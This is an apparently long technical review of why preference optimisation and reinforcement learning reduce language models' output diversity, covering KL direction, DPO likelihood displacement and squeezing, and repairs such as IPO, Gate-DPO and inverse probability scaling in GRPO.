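The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called reverse KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is called forward KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that a distribution fitted with it settles on one peak, and forward KL as mass-covering. Several papers therefore attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* does so for GRPO, and *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of divergence a neglected key to the problem.

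GX-Chen and colleagues think the target determines whether a trained language model's distribution has one peak or two. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so if training succeeds, it matches the target whichever direction of the divergence is used. They think the textbook picture is misleading here because it comes from fitting a simple shape, such as one bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. The bell curve can't match both, so the direction of the divergence determines how the fit is wrong.

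Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does change the target, which becomes

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the 60 per cent example with $\beta = 0.1$, A now gets 89 per cent and B gets 11, instead of 98 and 2. With $\beta = 0.01$, B still has 1.2 per cent, whereas under reverse KL its probability is about $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$. Forward KL is thus much gentler when the penalty is weak, although A still gets far more than 60 per cent. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio, as before.

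However, forward KL also leaves more probability on bad answers. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reverse KL optimum is then right 99.96 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the forward KL optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Tang and Munos, note that GRPO may already use forward KL by accident. In the earlier gradient formula for GRPO, the term $\beta(q_{i,t} - 1)$ averages, over fresh samples, to a forward KL penalty at each token. If GRPO does use forward KL, the formula for the reverse KL optimum describes its target only roughly.

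GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from any fixed target. A forward KL fit to the usual optimum would require imitating samples from that optimum, which nobody can draw directly. Some methods approximate this fit by sampling from the model and imitating only the high-scoring responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* instead builds a new target distribution from each group of sampled responses and approximates a forward KL fit to that. This changes both the target and the divergence, so any gain in diversity could come from either.

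### Every answer keeps some probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that a KL penalty rules out collapse. If the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, then so does the optimal policy, because the exponential of a finite reward is never zero. The paper concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

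The proof is correct, but the property is too weak to protect diversity. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so even a model trained with no penalty would have the property. A policy that splits its probability 98 to 2 between two answers also has it. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem where 60 per cent of the preferred samples use classical geometry and 40 per cent use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the solution. If the policy kept the 60–40 split, 16 attempts would almost certainly include one with coordinates. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, the chance is 24 per cent. For $\beta = 0.01$, finding one would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ samples on average.

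The penalty still helps. Without it, the optimal policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51 per cent of people prefer it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning, which seems to fit the formula. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability instead.

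### Changing the target

Work on the target goes back at least to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024). They used "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, and they traced it to lopsided reference policies. Such a reference can also nearly eliminate the majority's choice. If 60 per cent of people prefer A but the reference makes B 99 times as likely, the optimum gives A a probability of only 1.5 per cent, even with $\beta = 1$.

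They drew random pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how common such references are. The reference usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length. If so, the result is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems, because a model can express the same opinion in both long and short responses.

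Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi(\cdot \mid x)).$$

The optimal policy is then proportional to $\exp(r)$, so an answer that 60 per cent of people prefer gets 60 per cent of the probability. But this also removes the reference, which pushes the model towards normal text. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that was not trained on them may not score them low enough to keep their total probability small. In the experiments on OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. The difference was smaller on Llama-2-7B, where perplexity was 7.15, against 5.48 with the ordinary penalty.

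Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. With one setting on Llama-2-7B, this reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so a policy can match people's relative preferences better and still be less varied overall.

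Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but give it a separate weight. The KL penalty consists of two parts, a reward for high entropy and a penalty for responses that are unlikely under the reference, and $\beta$ normally multiplies both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses $\alpha$ for the entropy part and $\beta$ for the reference part. The optimum becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

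With $\alpha = 1$ and a neutral reference, A again gets 60 per cent, but the exponent on the reference makes nonsense more likely relative to sensible responses. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference makes a sensible response a million times as likely as a piece of nonsense, the exponent reduces that ratio to 4 before the reward has any effect. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the ratio is 1,000, but A's share rises to 88 per cent. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked best in practice.

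A simpler alternative to Soft Preference Learning is to train with DPO and then sample at a higher temperature. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, and text sampled at temperatures much above 1 soon turns into gibberish. Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole responses, while keeping them in the same order of probability. On Mistral-7B, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Compared with other sampling methods, such as dropping the least likely tokens, it was best on six of the nine. Quality still declined at high settings, but the text didn't become mostly nonsense.

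GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and picks as an anchor the good response $z$ that is most likely under the reference. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

$$r(x,z) + \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The added term exactly offsets the lower reference probability of $y$, so at the optimum all good responses are equally likely. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both about equally often.

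MARA's gains were smaller on open-ended questions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 3.96 distinct answers per question after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25. MARA did not improve on GRPO in diversity measured with embeddings, and all the trained models scored below the base model on that measure.

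MARA also gives every individual string above the threshold the same target probability, regardless of quality, so a garbled solution that passes the checker is as probable under the target as a clear one.

### When concentration is useful

Whether 98 to 2 is a distortion depends on why people disagreed. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used for chat, and that much of this is probably random error. If everyone would prefer A on reflection and 40 per cent clicked the wrong button, raising the odds to a high power works like a majority vote and corrects for the errors. If 40 per cent really do want B, the same operation nearly eliminates the answer they prefer. Both cases produce the same 60 to 40 vote, but asking the same people again would help tell them apart. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only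 for prompts that have no single correct answer.

When a problem has a single correct answer, the benefit of favouring a few answers depends on the problem's difficulty and the number of attempts. Slocum and colleagues gave versions of Mistral-7B up to 128 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and it usually did better on the first attempt. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10 per cent better than DPO at 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84.

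When a checker can verify answers, a model should usually concentrate on correct ones while keeping several ways of reaching them. The KL-penalised optimum partly achieves this by reducing errors while preserving the reference model's ratios among correct answers. But many recent training runs set the KL weight to zero. Every mixture of correct answers is then equally optimal, including one that repeats a single solution, so the training process alone determines which solutions the model keeps.

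## What DPO's training process adds to the loss of diversity

The formula for the optimal policy assumes that DPO can learn how often people prefer any response to any other. A real DPO run uses a fixed set of pairs, usually with one judgement per pair, and stops after a few epochs, so its policy can end up far from the optimal one. Some of the differences concentrate probability further, while others only move it to unintended responses, which doesn't necessarily reduce diversity.

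### Both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. In the earlier example, the chosen response gained 2 in log-likelihood and the rejected one lost 1, for a margin of 3. If the chosen response had lost 5 and the rejected one 8, the margin would still be 3 and the loss would be the same. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen responses become less likely while the loss improves.

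DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer even when it trains on a single prompt and the answer is one token. In one experiment, models read a statement and answered whether they agreed with it. With "No" chosen and "Never" rejected, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. With "Yes" chosen over "No", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this displacement was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings, such as "yes".

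"Yes" can gain because a language model scores a token by multiplying the token's vector by a hidden vector for the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden vector towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. Suppose "No" has the vector (2, 1), "Never" has (3, 0) and "Yes" has (−2, 1), where the first number roughly represents negation. The step is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). If the token vectors stay fixed, this changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, but the model becomes more likely to give the opposite of the chosen answer. These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token tends to lose more probability the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's.

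Whole responses interfere with each other in a similar way because they share the network's weights. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-likelihoods. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, show that a small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-likelihood by an amount proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The first term is the effect of raising the chosen response's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected one's. If $g_l$ points in a similar direction to $g_w$ and is sufficiently longer, the chosen response loses probability.

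Razin and colleagues' centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score has the same form with the sign reversed, but uses each response's summed hidden vectors instead of its gradient. A higher score therefore predicts a larger drop in the chosen response's likelihood. They trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen responses' likelihood fell more with every increase in the subset's score, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets made the chosen responses more likely. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

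Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that Rafailov and colleagues made in 2024. If responses come from the reference policy, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which can't be positive. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average. If two answers go from 50–50 to 98–2, one log-ratio rises by 0.67 and the other falls by 3.22, an average of −1.27. Chosen responses often resemble samples from the reference, because developers commonly use them for the supervised fine-tuning that produces it. A moderate fall in their average likelihood is thus no proof that something went wrong.

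### When one response always wins

If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, the DPO loss has a minimum at a finite margin, $\log 4/\beta$, which is 13.9 for $\beta = 0.1$. But most datasets record one judgement per pair, so in the data the chosen response is always preferred. The loss for such a pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, always falls as the margin $m$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.69 at $m = 0$, 0.31 at 10, 0.0067 at 50 and 0.000045 at 100. Raising $\beta$ makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin, but no value gives it a minimum, so $\beta$ no longer limits how far the policy can move from the reference.

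Azar and colleagues made this criticism in 2023. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, list it among DPO's known faults under the name reward divergence. Azar and colleagues' alternative, IPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that has a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target margin is 5, so margins of 0 and 10 give the same loss. If the dataset contains the same pair many times and A wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, the best margin is 3. If A and B start out equally likely, this makes A 20 times as likely as B, or 95 per cent of their total probability. With the same votes, DPO's optimum makes A about a million times as likely. When A always wins, IPO still stops at 148 to 1. In the 80 per cent case, IPO thus keeps B likely enough to be sampled sometimes,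 though far less often than its 20 per cent share of the vote.

Real DPO runs also end with a finite margin, because the updates weaken as the margin grows. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on about 5,000 pairs from the HH-RLHF chat dataset for five epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, and the margin reached 14.45 on average. A pair with that margin has a loss of 0.21, and its updates still have 38 per cent of their initial weight. More epochs would have increased the margin further, so the number of epochs partly determines how large the margin gets, which $\beta$ should control.

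### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second way in which lowering the probability of a rejected response changes the probabilities of other responses. It follows from the softmax, which turns token scores $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A unit gradient step that lowers $\log p_k$ changes token $k$'s score by $p_k - 1$ and raises every other token's score by its probability $p_i$. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase.

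Take four tokens, with D as the rejected one:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Change in score | +0.60 | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.95 |
| Probability after | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

B and C have higher scores than before but lower probabilities. The sum of the exponentials grew by a factor of 1.54, so a token's probability rises only if its score rises by more than log 1.54, or 0.43. A's probability rose by 0.11. Only about 0.04 of that came from D, and the rest came from B and C. Entropy fell from 1.03 to 0.81.

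The effect depends on which token training pushes down. The same step against A gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.06, so every other token becomes more likely and entropy rises to 1.15. According to Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which develops the analysis, squeezing is worst when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected token is already unlikely. Offline DPO tends to create both conditions. The rejected responses often come from another model, so they may be unlikely to begin with, and training makes them more so. *MaPPO* and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, also trace squeezing to the pressure on rejected responses. The second attributes it mainly to "easy negatives", responses the model can already reject with confidence.

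Cho and colleagues describe a related imbalance between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected one. Once the rejected response falls to 0.001, the loss is 400 times as sensitive to it. Cho and colleagues conclude that the updates can grow without bound. But the softmax mostly prevents this, because an unlikely token's probability hardly responds to a change in its score. The push on a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the imbalance remains but is bounded. A chosen token with probability 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1, while a rejected token with probability 0.01 gets a downward push of 0.99.

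DPO always pushes one response up while pushing another down, and this can cancel the squeeze. If C is the chosen token in the example and D the rejected one, the parts of the two steps that depend on the current probabilities cancel, so C's score rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the others don't change. The most likely token loses probability, and the new probabilities are 0.53, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.02.

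Ren points out that this cancellation requires both responses to have the same preceding text. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", they share a context only for the first two tokens. After that, no upward push in the same context offsets the downward push on each rejected token. To check that squeezing then builds up, Ren trained a toy model on random sequences to predict each of 16 possible tokens from the one before it. Raising the probability of some sequences without lowering others made the predictions flatter. Raising some and lowering an equal number of others made the predictions much more peaked.

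The cancellation also shows that squeezing and displacement are separate effects. In Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments, the chosen answer lost probability even though the squeeze from a single step should cancel, because both answers share the same context.

For language models, Ren tracked how likely many kinds of text were during offline DPO. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and even unrelated sentences became less likely. Only one constructed sequence became more likely, and it did so consistently. At each position, it contains the token to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the prompt and the preceding tokens of the chosen response. The sequence's increase in likelihood means that the next-token distributions became more peaked, which fits Ren's observation that models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases endlessly. But these tokens are predicted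 from a response in the dataset, whereas users see text that the model generates from its own earlier tokens. As with token entropy, more certainty at each token doesn't show how many different answers remain.

### What the likelihood measurements show

In Mouiche and Bahi's run on Pythia-410M, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the sequence of most likely tokens rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, but over 100 tokens that is only about 11 per cent less probability per token on average. In another set of runs in the same paper, with the same model, dataset and training budget, the chosen responses' log-likelihood fell by 4.84, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

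The effect also varies widely between models. On the same chat data, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. DPO therefore does not always cause squeezing.

Mouiche and Bahi also report that the log-likelihood of other text fell by 27.55, which they treat as collateral damage. This text contains replies to different prompts and sentences with the words in random order. A model loses no useful variety by becoming less likely to give such responses. A better test would track the likelihood of good answers to the same prompt that are neither the preferred nor the rejected response.

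None of these measurements is a count of the different answers a model gives. Razin and colleagues measured likelihoods and refusals; Cho and colleagues measured likelihoods, KL divergence and benchmark scores; and Mouiche and Bahi measured likelihoods and had a language model compare answers. Ren's toy experiment comes closest because it measured whole probability distributions, but only over 16 tokens. Slocum and colleagues compared the diversity of sampled text under DPO and Soft Preference Learning, but comparing trained models can't separate the effects of the training process from those of the target. Squeezing could plausibly contribute to the loss of diversity, but nobody has yet shown how much.

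### Good responses that the pairs leave out

Offline DPO never samples from the policy during training, so it gets no evidence that a response missing from its pairs is good. The loss also doesn't determine how probable such responses become. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. One policy keeps the chosen response at 0.4 and cuts the rejected one to 0.001, while another cuts them to 0.04 and 0.0001. Both make the chosen response 400 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But the first policy leaves 0.60 for all other responses and the second leaves 0.96. The loss doesn't depend on how this remaining probability is divided, so it could be spread over many good responses or concentrated on one bad response.

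Cho and colleagues saw probability move outside the pairs in a small network with four prompts and four possible responses to each. Two of the responses to each prompt were missing from the data, and DPO made some of the missing responses more likely. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, and the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily. They mention that Xu and colleagues had blamed this drift on the lack of sampling, but they argue that the form of the loss also contributes, because their own modified loss kept the combined probability stable on the same fixed pairs.

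Squeezing makes the coverage limit worse for diversity. A good answer that is absent from the data and less likely than the model's most likely answer can lose probability even though no one has judged it. An online run might still sample that answer and correct the mistake, which an offline run can't do. Some later methods add an exploration bonus to online DPO to make this correction more likely.

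Taking the pairs from the model itself doesn't guarantee good results. Razin and colleagues did this to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per prompt before training and labelled refusals as better. For over 70 per cent of prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

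Ren's analysis supports using rejected responses that the policy is likely to give, because lowering their probability causes less squeezing. Razin and colleagues' results support using pairs whose two responses differ clearly. A model's own samples are usually likely enough under the policy, but they are often too similar to each other, especially once the model has lost variety.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to add a term to the loss that keeps the chosen response likely. DPO+NLL adds the supervised loss on that response, with weight $\alpha$. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty whenever the response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. In Cho and colleagues' Qwen run, both methods made the chosen responses more likely, but DPO+NLL pushed their probability towards 100 per cent and moved much further from the reference model than DPOP did. With the common settings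 $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO+NLL's supervised term pushes up the probability of the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as its DPO term.

Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO instead replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The mixture can't fall to zero, so eventually the loss can fall only if the chosen response becomes more likely. If the loss falls at every step, a single chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, which is half with their preferred $\lambda = 0.5$. In single runs on IFEval, which tests instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.28 with Bounded-DPO, 73.53 with DPO+NLL and 72.73 with DPO.

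Cho and colleagues prove that, for a prompt with one preference pair, the Bounded-DPO loss is lowest when the chosen response has probability 1. They count this as an advantage over DPO, whose loss can approach its minimum no matter where the lost probability goes. But a policy at Bounded-DPO's optimum gives only one answer to that prompt, so anchoring can fix likelihood displacement and still reduce diversity.

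Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO weakens the push on a rejected response once it is already unlikely. It computes the geometric mean $s$ of the rejected response's token probabilities and multiplies that response's log-ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big).$$

At $s = 0.2$ the gate $g$ is 0.99, and training is almost the same as in DPO. At $s = 0.1$ the gate is 0.5, and at $s = 0.02$ it is 0.02. Training treats $g$ as a fixed number at each step, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the gate. The gate also slows the growth of the effective margin, so the upward push on the chosen response lasts longer.

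The table shows changes in log-likelihood for Pythia-410M on the chat data. DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term by the same factor for all pairs, and Cal-DPO pulls each log-ratio towards a fixed target. Ren and Sutherland propose extended fine-tuning, which first trains the model to imitate both the chosen and rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely when DPO begins.

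| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But on Pythia-410M, IPO, a much older method, removed over 90 per cent of the fall in their likelihood and reached the same margin. Most of the benefit in this test may therefore come from limiting the margin, which doesn't require a gate. Mouiche and Bahi also had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judge which answers were closer in meaning to a reference answer. Gated versions beat their ungated counterparts 52.0 to 68.7 per cent of the time. However, each comparison used only 30 prompts, and a preference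 for answers near one reference is weak evidence about variety.

Extended fine-tuning shows why likelihoods are an uncertain guide to quality. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, it did not improve the likelihood of the chosen responses. Yet when Ren compared answers after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the model with extended fine-tuning 69 per cent of the time and Claude 60 per cent. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary model.

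For the refusal task, Razin and colleagues instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and trained with unmodified DPO. This prevented the collapse in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised loss did. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Such a filter suits a task where every prompt calls for much the same response. In open-ended writing, it could discard most comparisons between two good answers, which are the pairs that could teach a model more than one good way to respond.

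## Why sampling from the current model does not prevent collapse

Policy-gradient methods can still lose variety because they train on answers sampled from the current policy, so the answers it already gives most often get the most reinforcement. These methods do avoid two weaknesses of offline DPO, which might help preserve variety. They can find good answers that no dataset contains, and the wrong answers they make less likely are mostly ones the policy often gives, which should weaken squeezing.

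### An answer's probability multiplies its own update

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, analyzes this for a policy that picks one of several outcomes, such as final answers. Outcome $i$ has a score $z_i$, a softmax probability $p_i$ and a reward $r_i$. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward $J = \sum_k p_k r_k$, so there is no sampling noise.

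1. Differentiating $J$ with respect to a score gives $p_i r_i - p_i \sum_k p_k r_k = p_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the outcome's advantage.
2. The softmax denominator cancels in a ratio, so $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$.
3. The log-ratio of two outcomes therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Take three answers, of which A and B are correct. The average reward is 0.8, and one step of size 1 has these effects:

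| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Change in score | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| Probability after | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Responses A and B are equally good, but A gets the larger update because the policy samples it more often. The log of their probability ratio rises by 0.04, so A goes from 1.67 to 1.73 times as likely as B.

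Sinha and colleagues conclude that such ratios grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, even between tied answers and whatever the optimisation algorithm, entropy bonus or KL penalty. Their equation doesn't support all of this. For two correct answers, the advantage equals the probability of failure, $f$, so the drift is $f(p_A - p_B)$ and shrinks as failures become rarer. If we solve the equation from the starting point in the table, A is 3.75 times as likely as B when failures have fallen to 1 per cent, and about 28 times as likely when they have fallen to 0.01 per cent, which takes more than 80 times as long. A does eventually dominate, but the long-run ratio grows only with the square root of training time. Unequal rewards don't produce lasting exponential growth either. With only two outcomes whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the drift is $2\Delta p_1 p_2$, which also approaches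 zero as one outcome's probability approaches 1.

The drift also depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient rescales the update to remove the factor $p_i$, so the drift becomes $r_i - r_j$, which is zero when the rewards are equal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps less because it multiplies all of a prompt's advantages by the same factor. A and B therefore reach the same ratio at each failure rate as they would without it, only sooner.

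A large initial lead makes the multiplier much more harmful. If the policy starts by failing half the time and giving A five times as often as B, then by the equation A makes up 98 per cent of correct answers once the failure rate falls to 1 per cent. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a policy moved across a grid towards either of two equally rewarded goals, with 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. Trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy reached both goals early in training but by the end went to the easier one nearly every time.

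With a KL penalty, the objective is no longer expected reward, so the theorem doesn't apply. Each answer's reward is in effect $r_i - \beta \log(p_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$. If the ratio of A's probability to B's rises above its value under the reference, A's penalised reward falls below B's, and training lowers the ratio again. In the example, with the starting policy as the reference, the optimum keeps the ratio at 5 to 3. The multiplier is therefore most dangerous when the KL weight is zero.

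### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues cancel the multiplier by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. In the three-answer example, the log-ratio of A to B then changes by −0.4 instead of +0.04, so B catches up. The policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, so A and B each have probability one half.

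The GRPO version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains the correct answer A four times, another correct answer B twice, and two different wrong answers. The scaled rewards are 1/0.5 = 2 for A, 1/0.25 = 4 for B and 0 for the wrong answers, with a mean of 2. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0 for A, 2 for B and −2 for the wrong answers, before division by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO would have pushed up every copy of A and B equally, which favors A because it has twice as many copies. A floor on the estimated frequency keeps rare answers from getting extreme rewards.

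HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers, suits this method well. In one task, the model must propose causal graphs on four nodes that fit some observations. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B Instruct and measured the share of valid answers that appeared in its samples, averaged over five random seeds. FlowRL, their other baseline, is also designed to match probabilities to rewards.

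| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO found only 17.6 per cent of the causal graphs, hardly more than GRPO, because four samples give a very rough estimate of frequency. The 43.9 per cent figure is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor. In a separate test with a small model that designs drug molecules, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 different molecules above a high reward threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method.

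The method works only when answers repeat within a group. If a group consists of eight different essays, each has a frequency of 1/8, so the method multiplies every reward by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation then removes. Probability proportional to reward is also a questionable target when there are many mediocre answers. If one answer has a reward of 1 and 99 others have 0.1, the best one gets only 9 per cent of the probability.

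### Lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

The equation treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Song and colleagues looked for side effects by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, 7,500 easier ones from MATH and 3,840 harder ones from the DAPO dataset. They counted the different final answers each model gave to each problem over all of training and compared this with the count from an equal number of samples from the untrained model.

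As the model learned to concentrate on correct answers to the problems it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers to the problems it hadn't. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so if problems didn't affect each other, the trained model would have kept answering its unsolved problems as the base model does. The model in training solved problems faster than the base model at first, but the base model eventually solved more with the same number of samples.

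Part of the gap in distinct answers could arise because each model's average covers the problems it has not yet solved. The base model has solved more, so its remaining problems may be harder and produce more varied wrong answers. But this can't explain why the trained model solved fewer problems. Song and colleagues respond with exploration bonuses based on how often the model has given each answer.

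*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports the idea that problems influence each other. It studies training without correct answers, where the model generates its own reward, for example by majority vote. Removing a direction of change shared by all the problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But a model that rewards itself can also reinforce its own mistakes, so the effect may be weaker when a checker supplies the reward.

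### Entropy collapse and how to control it

Token entropy often falls close to zero early in GRPO training, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in which entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

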